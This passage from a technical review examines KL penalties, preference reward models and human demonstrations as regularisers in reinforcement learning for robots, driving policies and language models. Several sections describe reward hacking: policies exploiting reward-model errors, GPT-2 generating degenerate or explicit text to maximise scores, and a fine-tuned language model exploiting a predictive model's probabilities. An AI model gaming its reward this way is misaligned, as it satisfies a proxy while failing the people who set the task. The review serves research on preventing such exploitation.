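A small α limits how much task reward the policy will give up for a higher learned score. It doesn't by itself limit how strange the finger positions become, because the pen formula gives many positions the same reward. Among positions with equal task reward, even a tiny weight on the learned score makes the one with the highest learned score optimal, and that position may score highest because of an error in the reward model.

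Suppose three grips remove the cap equally well. The reference policy crosses its fingers 69.9% of the time, curls them 30% of the time and splays them rigidly 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these grips at −2, 1 and, mistakenly, 3. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.2, the best policy is as follows:

| α | Crossed | Curled | Splayed | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% | 47% | 0.3% | −0.6 |
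| 0.2 | 10% | 88% | 2% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 67% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 3.0 |

The task reward is the same in every row, so measuring task success would not reveal the exploitation, and the learned score improves with each row. A small weight α reduces exploitation here, but only because the KL penalty opposes it, and the shares depend on α/β. Without the penalty, the best policy splays its fingers in every row, and a smaller α probably only makes training take longer to reach that policy.

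Ding and colleagues fine-tuned without a KL penalty. Presumably, the hands stayed near familiar behaviour because training in each round was limited and new comparisons were added between rounds, while the small weight slowed the drift. An engineer who used the same weight but trained ten times longer on a fixed reward model would have much less protection.

The task reward can also move the policy away from the behaviour the labellers saw, whatever the value of α. If the hand learns a new and faster way to grip the cap, the reward model has to score movements unlike those it was trained on. Its scores may then be wrong, even though the change came from optimising the task reward and not those scores.

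The experiments described so far don't show how much a small weight helps. Ding and colleagues didn't ask people to compare policies trained at different weights, and apparently neither did Nayak and colleagues. Gao and colleagues had no separate task reward. A direct test would fine-tune policies at several weights, with and without a KL penalty, and continue well past the usual stopping point. People who had not supplied the training labels would then compare runs that did the task equally well.

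## Preference reward models in language model training

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually use a learned score as the goal, because no formula can measure whether a reply is helpful or a story is vivid, and they restrain the model with a KL penalty. They now also train language models on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check. The result of the check then serves as the task reward, and developers can add a preference-trained score to keep the text readable, polite or useful.

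### Style from people, coherence from the penalty

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue short book excerpts by 24 tokens. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive one. Their written instructions did not ask whether the continuation made sense. The researchers relied on the KL penalty, rather than the labellers' choices, to keep the text coherent and on topic, so they call the penalty an important part of the task's definition.

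They also trained a model without it, using an automatic score for positive sentiment in place of human labels. The model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the scoring program rated 99.97% likely to be positive. It still produced gibberish when they added a bonus for randomness.

In the experiments with human labels, the researchers set a target for the KL divergence and let the program adjust the penalty's strength, β. At each update, β rose by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and fell if it was below. The target was 10 for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. A model that produced only the happiest one in 22,000 of the starting model's continuations would have a divergence of ln 22,000, or about 10. A target of 10 therefore allowed very strong selection, but only among texts the starting model could have written. After 5,000 human comparisons,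 labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the starting model's for 88% of excerpts in the happy task and 86% in the descriptive task.

A programming mistake showed that the KL penalty can keep text coherent without keeping its content acceptable. The mistake reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English, whatever excerpt it was given.

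### One recipe with checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's training method in unusual detail. The company's researchers first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards from only two rules, one for a correct answer and one for marking off the reasoning in the required format. They left out learned reward models because they had found that the model being trained could exploit them in large-scale training. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and neither rule penalised these problems.

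The finished model, R1, went through four steps:

1. The researchers trained the base model to reproduce thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, readable style.
2. They applied reinforcement learning with the two rules and a third reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the intended language.
3. They trained the base model again on about 800,000 examples, combining selected reasoning with other material such as writing and question answering.
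4. They ran a second stage of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. Only the last 400 included general requests and preference-based rewards.

The paper writes the reward in the fourth step as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The terms in this sum mostly apply to different prompts, unlike those in the similar weighted sum used for robot hands. Answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems receive the rule-based reward, while answers to general requests receive a score from a reward model. As described, the preference score is therefore never weighed against correctness for the same answer. It can affect how the model writes up a proof only indirectly, because the same network handles both kinds of prompt.

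DeepSeek's researchers trained two reward models for general requests. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the company, judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. They trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

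The helpfulness model scored only the final summary shown to the user, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Any improvement in the readability of the reasoning must therefore have come mainly from the examples and the language reward. The language reward, a hand-written rule, slightly lowered performance, but the researchers kept it because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

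They limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, argues instead that the preference rewards came later because they were feasible only once the earlier steps had made the model's reasoning robust. Both reasons could be right. But if fragile reasoning were the only problem, a model that reasoned robustly could train on preference rewards indefinitely, whereas the risk of reward hacking grows with every additional step.

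The KL penalty can't have provided much protection against exploitation of the reward models over a long run. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, its coefficient was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. The second stage kept most of these settings. Like the limits on single updates in TRPO and PPO, a penalty with a moving reference doesn't hold the policy near its starting point. Early stopping seems to have been the main restraint.

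### What the last stage changed

The paper reports test results after each step.

| Test | R1-Zero | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred responses) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred responses) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
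| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

The last step raised scores on the two preference tests by 25 and 17 points, and on the mathematics tests by less than two. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives the same figures. The preference rewards are the most likely cause, since reinforcement learning in step 2 had raised scores on one preference test by six points and lowered them on the other by four. Repeating the last step without the preference rewards would show whether they caused the gains.

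However, these gains are weak evidence about human preferences, because language models judge both preference tests. DeepSeek-V3 also made the training comparisons using ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the improvement may reflect a closer fit to the preferences of language-model judges.

Making the model's output more readable may also have lowered its maths scores. Training on the conversational examples cut the AIME score from 77.9 to 59.0, a drop the researchers attribute to the small number of examples. Later training steps recovered the loss on AIME, but the finished model still scored nine points below R1-Zero on CNMO.

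### Scoring a checked answer for quality as well

Other methods apply both a checker and a reward model to the same answer. The simplest way is to add the two scores, but a high score from the reward model can then outweigh the checker's rejection of a wrong answer. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, found that naively combining the scores made training unstable. Their alternative, HERO, uses the reward model to rank answers only within the group the checker accepted and within the group it rejected.

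For each problem, the model writes several answers. Let s be an answer's position among the learned scores in its own group, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Its reward is then

- rejected answers: −a + 2a × s
- accepted answers: 1 − b + 2b × s

where a and b set how much the learned score can matter. As long as a + b is below 1, every accepted answer earns more than every rejected one. Here is an invented example with a and b both 0.05:

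| Answer | Checker | Learned score | Verdict + 0.5 × learned score | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 4 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| B | Right | 1 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| C | Wrong | 5 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| D | Wrong | −2 | −1.0 | −0.05 |

Simple addition would teach the model to prefer the wrong answer C to the right answer B. HERO keeps them far apart.

The learned score also gives the model something to learn from when all its answers to a problem are right or all are wrong. GRPO learns by comparing rewards within a group of answers, so it gets no training signal if a checker alone gives them all the same reward. Checkers also make mistakes. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, the best rule-based checker Tao and colleagues tried accepted no wrong answers but only 68% of the right ones.

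HERO also multiplies the rewards for each problem by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the learned scores vary more. Standard GRPO would cancel this weight when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The weight raised accuracy in the paper's tests, so the implementation presumably applies it after the division or skips the division.

The same division would make a and b irrelevant whenever the checker gives all the answers the same verdict. Rewards of −0.05, 0 and 0.05 become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do rewards of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. In those groups the reward model alone would determine what the policy learns, and a smaller range would not weaken its effect. A small range therefore limits the reward model's influence only in groups that mix right and wrong answers.

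Tao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 problems at a time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four sets of test problems that are easy to check and two that are hard to check.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
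| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row, but the margins varied widely. The reward model's two scores of 55.1 come from identical figures on all four tests, which looks like a copying error. HERO also had the highest averages with a second, weaker model, but not the highest score on every test. After training on easily checked problems, that model scored 28.4% on one of the hard sets with HERO, compared with 31.6% with the checker alone.

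These figures all measure whether the final answer was correct. Nobody rated how clear or natural the solutions were, and the reward model specialised in mathematics, so it mostly added another estimate of correctness. HERO is relevant here mainly because its formula could include a readability score without letting good prose compensate for a wrong answer.

Scoring readability would probably need different settings. Ranking the rejected answers improved accuracy more than ranking the accepted ones, presumably because it gave credit for partly correct work and for right answers that the checker had missed. With a readability score, ranking the rejected answers would reward well-written mistakes. Setting a to zero and keeping b would limit the preference to answers that passed the check. Girgis and colleagues' experiment with short answers had a similar aim but constrained only average correctness,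 so individual wrong answers could still earn credit for style.

### Does training still need the KL penalty?

The best-known evidence against the penalty comes from *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a network's original weights and trains small additional matrices whose product is added to them. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer applied LoRA to a model with 7 billion parameters, and the trainable part amounted to about 0.2% of the model. They trained it with PPO on a reward model built from human comparisons, then used language models as simulated judges to compare its responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

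The model won 48.2% of the comparisons without any penalty, 46.7% with the usual KL penalty, and 49.8% with a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA is itself a strong regulariser because it leaves most of the network untouched. They lacked the hardware to test whether the penalty matters more when all the weights are trained.

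The differences are also small. The choice of 805 instructions alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.8 points. Using a different sample-based estimator of the same KL divergence gave 49.0%, so the choice of estimator made more difference than removing the penalty. These results suggest that the penalty did not visibly help in a training run of 100 steps, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding about KL penalties.

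Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty to a reference policy as of 2026, whereas many other regularisers had appeared with one generation of models and vanished with the next. He also describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues that supports limiting divergence from the starting model. They found that this divergence predicted how much a fine-tuned model forgot of its earlier skills, with an R² of 0.96.

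But the same work found that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model by itself. The policy learns from its own outputs, which are things it already does fairly often. Supervised training on text from another source can move it much further. After training models on a navigation task, Chu and colleagues, cited by Lambert, changed how directions were expressed. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training reduced it to 1.3%. If the algorithm already limits drift, an explicit penalty may add little.

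The case for dropping the penalty is much stronger for a checker's reward than for a preference score, because the checker's reward has a maximum. Any correct answer earns the full reward, so a policy that already solves a problem gains nothing by writing more strangely. A learned score can usually keep rising as the text moves further from anything people judged. The model that wrote "easily easily easily!" also learned from its own outputs, but this did not keep it near ordinary English. A policy trained on a preference score without a penalty needs some other limit, such as the short training in DeepSeek's recipe.

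A win rate also doesn't measure whether text has stayed close to human writing. If judges like a style that people rarely use, removing the penalty may raise both the win rate and the distance from human writing.

### Preferred text and human-written text

A KL penalty keeps a language model close to its starting model, which learned largely from text that people wrote. The starting model is therefore a rough stand-in for human writing, though a less accurate one than it used to be. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages used to train its base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

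Ziegler and colleagues directly measured the gap between the text people prefer and the text people write. They trained GPT-2 on 60,000 human comparisons to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then had labellers compare its summaries with several alternatives. The scores below are averages of ROUGE, a measure of how closely each system's wording matched summaries written by people.

| Summaries | Overlap, Reddit | Overlap, news | Lost to the preference-trained model, Reddit | Lost to it, news |
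|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained model | 11.2 | 28.7 | – | – |
| Model trained on human summaries | 11.9 | 31.1 | 97% | 80% |
| Trained on human summaries, then preferences | 12.5 | 31.6 | 80% | 74% |
| First three sentences of the text | 11.8 | 31.6 | 45% | 40% |
| Written by people | – | – | 96% | 84% |

Labellers overwhelmingly preferred the preference-trained model's summaries to those written by people. Both models trained on human summaries resembled human wording more closely, but lost heavily in labellers' comparisons. Training on preferences had made the model's summaries more appealing to labellers but less like the ones people write.

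The preferred model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Its news summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, compared with 5% for human summaries. Although people had written nearly every sentence it produced, they don't normally summarise by copying.

The copying model was more accurate than the model trained on human summaries. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit and 30 news summaries from each, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 of the other model's. But they doubt that accuracy explains why labellers preferred the copying model's summaries to human ones. Copied sentences were quick to check, and the researchers suspect that some labellers used copying as a shortcut for judging quality. The human summaries also varied in quality.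 Few people would choose "Emma music gud yes very love magic", which one Reddit user wrote to summarise a long, heartfelt post about a musician.

These results come from a small model and from labellers whose work the researchers found hard to monitor, so the gap is probably a different size in current systems. DeepSeek's preference tests can't provide an updated estimate, because they measure which responses model judges prefer, not how far the responses differ from human writing.

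A set of texts can be unlike human writing even if each one looks human. The usual KL penalty does little to prevent this, because it stays small even when a policy loses most of the reference policy's variety. Suppose the starting model opens a story in ten equally common ways and the fine-tuned model always uses the one labellers like best. The divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3, well below the target of 10 that Ziegler and colleagues set for happy continuations. A reader couldn't detect the repetition from one story but would notice it at once in a hundred.

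## Regularising with human demonstrations

Unlike a language model, a robot hand or simulated car that learns by trial and error does not start from a model of what people do, so engineers have to build one from recordings. They can either train a model to imitate the recorded actions and penalise the policy for departing from it, or train a network to distinguish recorded human motion from the policy's and reward motion that the network classifies as human.

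### Cloning people and penalising departures

Training with an anchor policy has four steps:

1. Researchers record people doing the task and list, for each moment, what the person could observe and which action they took.
2. They train a network by behaviour cloning, so that it gives the recorded actions as high a probability as possible.
3. They freeze this network, which becomes the anchor policy.
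4. They train a separate policy on the task reward, minus a weight λ times the divergence between its action probabilities and the anchor's in each situation it meets.

The clone is often bad at the task because a small error takes it into a situation slightly unlike the recordings, where it makes a larger error. In the fourth step, trial and error can correct these mistakes while the penalty preserves the human style.

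*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used anchor policies in board games. Its chess experiments started from Maia, a program that imitates the moves of online players in a given rating band. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to play well below their level, probably because it doesn't look ahead as strong players do.

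The researchers therefore added a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × τ × √(visits to all moves) / (visits to this move + 1)

where Q is the move's estimated value, τ is the probability the clone gives it, and c is a constant. A large c keeps the search close to the clone, and a small c lets the estimated values decide. Grill and colleagues had shown that this kind of search approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty, so c has much the same role as λ. The table shows how often the program's top choice matched the move a person actually played.

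| Players | Clone alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the program match people more closely, and with some settings it also beat the clone in over 90% of games. The gains in accuracy are small but well above the standard error of about 0.1 points. They are largest for strong chess players, which fits the idea that these players plan further ahead. Too much search reduced the match for everyone. These results measure how well the program matched what people do, but nobody judged whether the games looked human.

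In games that need cooperation, a policy trained without human data can fail. Diplomacy has seven players, who move at the same time and depend on temporary alliances. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier program, DORA, that learned only by playing copies of itself. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone but copies of itself. In Jacob and colleagues' method for Diplomacy, each player's objective is its expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from an anchor policy trained to imitate humans. The method predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone did and played much better.

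### Thirty minutes of human driving

Drivers also rely on shared conventions, which cars trained only with copies of themselves may not learn. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how much human driving data an anchor needs. An earlier driving study had run only 140 million simulated steps, and another had used an anchor trained on all 500,000 scenes of Waymo's open dataset.

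Their simulator takes nine-second scenes from that dataset and copies the roads, the starting positions and each road user's destination. One policy controls every road user in the scene. It earns 1 when a road user reaches its destination and loses 1 when one collides or leaves the road. The reward has no terms for lanes, speed or giving way.

The human data came only from the recording car, which an expert drove, because other vehicles' tracks were noisier and their drivers' skill was unknown. The recordings contain positions but no actions, so the researchers inferred each action as the movement and turn between one position and the next. Two hundred scenes gave 30 minutes of driving. The policy then trained from scratch for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, with λ set to 0.075. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

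In the main test, the policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while all other road users followed their recorded paths. The comparison model, SMART, was trained by imitation and then further in simulation.

| Training | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
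| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the anchor cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of the model trained on 52 days of data. The anchor itself drove poorly, completing only 37% of these scenes without mishap, so most of the policy's skill evidently came from simulated experience.

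Ten minutes of demonstrations was too little, because although at-fault collisions fell, total collisions rose above the level without an anchor. The increase came from collisions in which the policy's car did not count as at fault, which occurred in 2.5% of scenes, compared with 0.6% without an anchor. Replayed vehicles cannot brake in response to the policy's car, so if it waits where the recorded driver moved on, the vehicle behind may run into it. A live driver would avoid many of these collisions, but perhaps not all, and a car that stops unpredictably is partly to blame for being hit.

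The anchored cars also left the road more often. The collision and road-departure rates add up to 3.3% without an anchor and 3.4% with the 30-minute anchor (a few scenes may be counted twice). Some of the departures may be artefacts, because the simulator also records a departure in about 1% of scenes when it replays the human drives. Still, the 30-minute result shows better handling of other road users but no clear improvement in overall safety.

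The clearest change was in speed. Since later rewards count for less, the unanchored policy rushed, and finished in 38 steps on average, while the anchored one took 64. The average distance ahead of or behind the human driver fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6. Collisions also became milder. Without an anchor, 23% of those analysed changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% with one. (These percentages fit 20 collisions out of 86 and one out of 51, fewer than the totals the researchers give.)

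The anchor raised the realism score, which compares simulated traffic with recordings, from 0.680 to 0.725, and more human data did not raise it further. SMART scored 0.755 but crashed more, so closely resembling recorded traffic does not guarantee safe driving.

The headline comparison has several limits. The 30 minutes of demonstrations don't include the maps, starting points and destinations, which came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With only ten scenes, the anchored policy caused collisions in 14% of tests. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the 30-minute policy's at-fault rate was 2.6%, compared with 2.7% for SMART and 4.9% for the unanchored policy. When simple rule-based drivers that could react replaced the recorded traffic in these scenes, the anchor helped less, with rates of 2.8% for the 30-minute policy and 3.8% for the unanchored one. No person drove alongside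 any of the policies, and the researchers acknowledge that performance with replayed traffic may not carry over to the road.

### What the direction of the divergence changes

KL divergence is not symmetrical. The penalty described so far in this report, and the one Jacob and colleagues used for Diplomacy, is KL(policy, anchor), which averages over the policy's actions. Cornelisse and colleagues used KL(anchor, policy), which averages over the anchor's:

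sum over actions of τ(action) × ln[τ(action)/π(action)]

where τ is the anchor and π the policy. In an invented example, a car meets a narrow gap and can wait, edge forward or swerve.

| | Waits | Edges forward | Swerves | KL(policy, anchor) | KL(anchor, policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that nearly always waits | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 2.08 |
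| Policy that often swerves | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.22 |

KL(policy, anchor) is larger for the policy that swerves, because the anchor almost never swerves. KL(anchor, policy) is larger for the policy that has stopped edging forward, because people often edge forward. The first direction is therefore better for preventing behaviour that people avoid, and the second is better for preserving the variety of what they do.

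The second direction, KL(anchor, policy), only weakly penalises actions the anchor never takes. If a policy moves a fifth of its probability to such an action and shrinks the rest in proportion, KL(anchor, policy) is only −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, no matter how strange the action is, while KL(policy, anchor) is infinite. This may have mattered little in the driving study, because the task reward already penalised the worst of these actions, such as hitting another car. If the task reward encouraged strange behaviour, the regulariser would need to use the first direction.

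KL(anchor, policy) is also attractive in practice because, apart from a constant, it equals the behaviour-cloning loss with the anchor's choices as the labels. The policy therefore continues to learn by imitation in the situations it reaches, not only in those recorded in human demonstrations.

### A style reward from a discriminator

The other main method, adversarial motion priors (AMP), needs no record of actions. Peng and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for animated characters. In *Manipulate as Human*, Ma, Tian and Gao (2025) applied AMP to a robot arm that hammers a nail. People swing a hammer back before they strike, whereas a robot trained only to complete the task tends to move the hammer straight to the nail.

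The researchers filmed two people hammering, in five clips of less than a second each. Software located the hip, elbow, wrist and hand in each frame, and the researchers matched these to parts of the robot. A network called the discriminator then learned to give a number D to each pair of successive states, close to 1 for human motion and close to −1 for the policy's. Its loss was

average of (D − 1)² over human motion + average of (D + 1)² over the policy's motion + a smoothness penalty

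The smoothness penalty discourages D from changing sharply around the human examples, which steadies the training. The policy's reward was

0.6 × task reward + 0.4 × max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

where the second term is the style reward. The policy and the discriminator train in alternation, so the discriminator always learns from recent attempts.

Ignoring the smoothness penalty, the best D for a movement is (h − p)/(h + p), where h is how common the movement is in the human clips and p is how common it is in the policy's runs. If the policy makes the movement four times as often as people do, D is −0.6 and the style reward is 0.36. If people make it four times as often as the policy does, D is 0.6 and the reward is 0.96. If both make it equally often, D is 0 and the reward is 0.75. When this holds for every movement, the style reward no longer favours any of them.

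| Measure (average of ten simulated trials) | With style reward | Same training without it | Planned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from human path | 0.29 | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Impulse on the nail | 4,238 | 2,507 | 2,351 |
| Impulse per unit of energy | 1.56 | 1.26 | 1.34 |

The distance is a Fréchet distance, the largest gap between two paths when both are followed from start to finish at whatever pace keeps them closest. The style reward brought the arm much closer to the human path and also made it hit harder. The units given for impulse imply a blow like that of a slow-moving car, so only the ratios seem meaningful. By contrast, the human-like regulariser in Ding and colleagues' study of robot hands somewhat reduced task success. Hammering is a favourable case because the human swing is also an effective way to deliver force. The researchers also ran the policy on a real arm, but they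 report no success rates and asked nobody to judge its motion.

A discriminator needs no human labelling, because the source of each motion determines its label. If the policy finds a strange movement that scores well, its next recordings are added to the non-human examples and the score falls. A preference model needs new human answers to correct the same mistake.

But the discriminator's labels show only where a movement came from, not how good it is. The discriminator may rely on any difference between the two sources, including camera noise or the proportions of the robot's arm, which a person comparing two videos would probably ignore. It also penalises movements that people would like but never make. It has no labels for ranking two robot movements that are both unlike a person's, which a preference model can do.

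With five short clips, a discriminator could also memorise the human examples. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, analyse a method that limits memorisation by penalising large learned rewards. It also uses a KL penalty to keep the policy near a reference policy, which may be a behaviour clone. They prove that the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice runs and N the number of demonstrations. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many runs and demonstrations, rather than the four times as many that a square-root rate would require. The proof covers this regularised form of imitation, without a separate task reward.

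### Human action segments and traffic statistics

Demonstrations can also restrict what the policy can do. Guo and colleagues cut human demonstrations of robot-hand tasks into segments of up to nine actions and trained a network to compress them into a limited set of codes. The policy chooses a code, and the network turns it into a segment suited to the current situation. The policy can therefore produce only movements the network learned from people, which makes this a hard limit with no weight to tune.

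Evaluators chose the best version 71% of the time in comparisons that were mostly between agents, close to the 74% for human recordings. When it was compared directly with human recordings, they chose it 39% of the time; 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. The restriction lowered this algorithm's average success rate from 68% to 52%, and its success rate at hammering from 100% to 56%. Two weaker algorithms succeeded more often with the segments than without them, presumably because the demonstrations provided movements they had not found on their own.

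Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, reward a traffic model for statistical realism. The model continues a recorded scene several times, and a formula scores the whole group by how much probability these continuations give to the speeds, gaps and road positions that really occurred. The researchers then credit each continuation with the amount the score falls when it is left out. For example, if the score falls from a typical 0.78 to 0.77, that continuation receives a credit of 0.01.

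Together with a KL penalty to the original model, this raised realism on the official test from 0.7824 to 0.7867. The gain is small, but it put the model first among those the researchers compared. Rewarding the model only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road slightly lowered realism on their validation scenes. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that the realism measure is a proxy, and that scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the measure.

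### What recordings leave out

Driving suits anchor policies because the person and the policy control the same kind of vehicle. Replaying the actions that Cornelisse and colleagues inferred put the car within about 0.1 metres of its recorded path. Human and robot arms have different joints and lengths, and Ma and colleagues describe their own matching of the two as rough. If the robot can't reach a human posture, a discriminator can tell it from a human by that alone, and the style reward may stay low whatever the policy does. Training an anchor policy from video of a person is harder still, because it requires the robot's actions, which the video doesn't contain.

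Recordings also cover only some situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines clones that describe each action by a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Far from the recorded situations, the spread can shrink towards zero although the clone has no evidence for its choice. The KL penalty includes

(difference between the two means)² / (2 × spread²)

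so a difference of 0.3 contributes 4.5 when the spread is 0.1 and 450 when it is 0.01. The policy then pays an enormous penalty for departing from what is only a guess. Cornelisse and colleagues' version is less exposed to this, because their divergence runs the other way and stays finite as long as the policy gives the anchor's choice some probability.

An anchor also preserves the demonstrators' faults. Averaging over many players removes some of these faults, and Jacob and colleagues note that clones of weak chess players seem to play better than the players themselves. But averaging can't remove a habit that all the demonstrators share. Cornelisse and colleagues' policies far outperformed their anchors, so training on the task reward must correct some faults, though the researchers say they don't fully understand how. The task reward creates no pressure to correct faults that don't lower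 it.

### Can a policy slip past a cloned anchor?

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty to a clone can permit behaviour the demonstrator would never show, even if the clone is as good as the data allow. The flawed pen reward described earlier illustrates the problem. Throwing the cap raises the reward from 0.91 to about 4.8 per step. The demonstrators would never throw it, so KL(policy, demonstrators) would be infinite for a policy that did. But a limited set of recordings can't show that they would never throw it, so a clone trained on them might give throwing a probability of, say, one in a thousand. A policy that always throws then incurs a one-off penalty of ln 1,000 = 6.9, or 1.4 with a multiple of 0.2, which is less than the extra reward of about 3.9 it gains in a single step.

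Behaviour cloning makes KL(demonstrator, clone) small and the penalty makes KL(policy, clone) small, but neither puts any limit on KL(policy, demonstrator).

Cohen and colleagues then show how cheap bad behaviour can become in new situations. Their clone is an ideal one that weighs every computer program that could have produced the recorded actions. Each extra bit of program length halves a program's initial weight. The argument runs as follows:

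1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator well, and choose an event that has never happened, such as the room lights turning green.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
3. Both programs fit the recordings equally well, since the event is not in them.
4. The second program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event and the reward, plus one number and a small constant. Call the total n bits.
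5. The clone must therefore give the second program at least 1/2ⁿ of the first one's weight, so switching to the reward-seeking policy after the event costs a KL divergence of at most about n bits.

This total covers the rest of the policy's life, however long that is. If n were 100, it would be about 69 in the units used here, or 0.007 per step over 10,000 steps. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and the researchers prove that the number of such events falls extremely slowly.

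The proof shows that such a policy exists but does not show that training would find it. PPO changes a policy in small steps from its current behaviour, and training a pen policy in a simulator does not involve a search for rare events to exploit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the exact failure. They fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty to a purely predictive one, and found that the fine-tuned model exploited the probability that the predictive model still assigned to simple behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say it does not confirm their argument's claim that high-reward policies are especially simple.

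Another reply is that real clones are not ideal reasoners. The bell-curve clones described above become too certain in unfamiliar situations, which makes the penalty too strong instead of too weak. This offers little reassurance, because an engineer can't tell in advance which error a given clone will make.

The argument also assumes that nearly maximal reward is harmful. This is plausible for a capable system that could interfere with its own reward, but much less plausible for a nine-second drive in which the maximum reward is 1, given for arriving without a crash.

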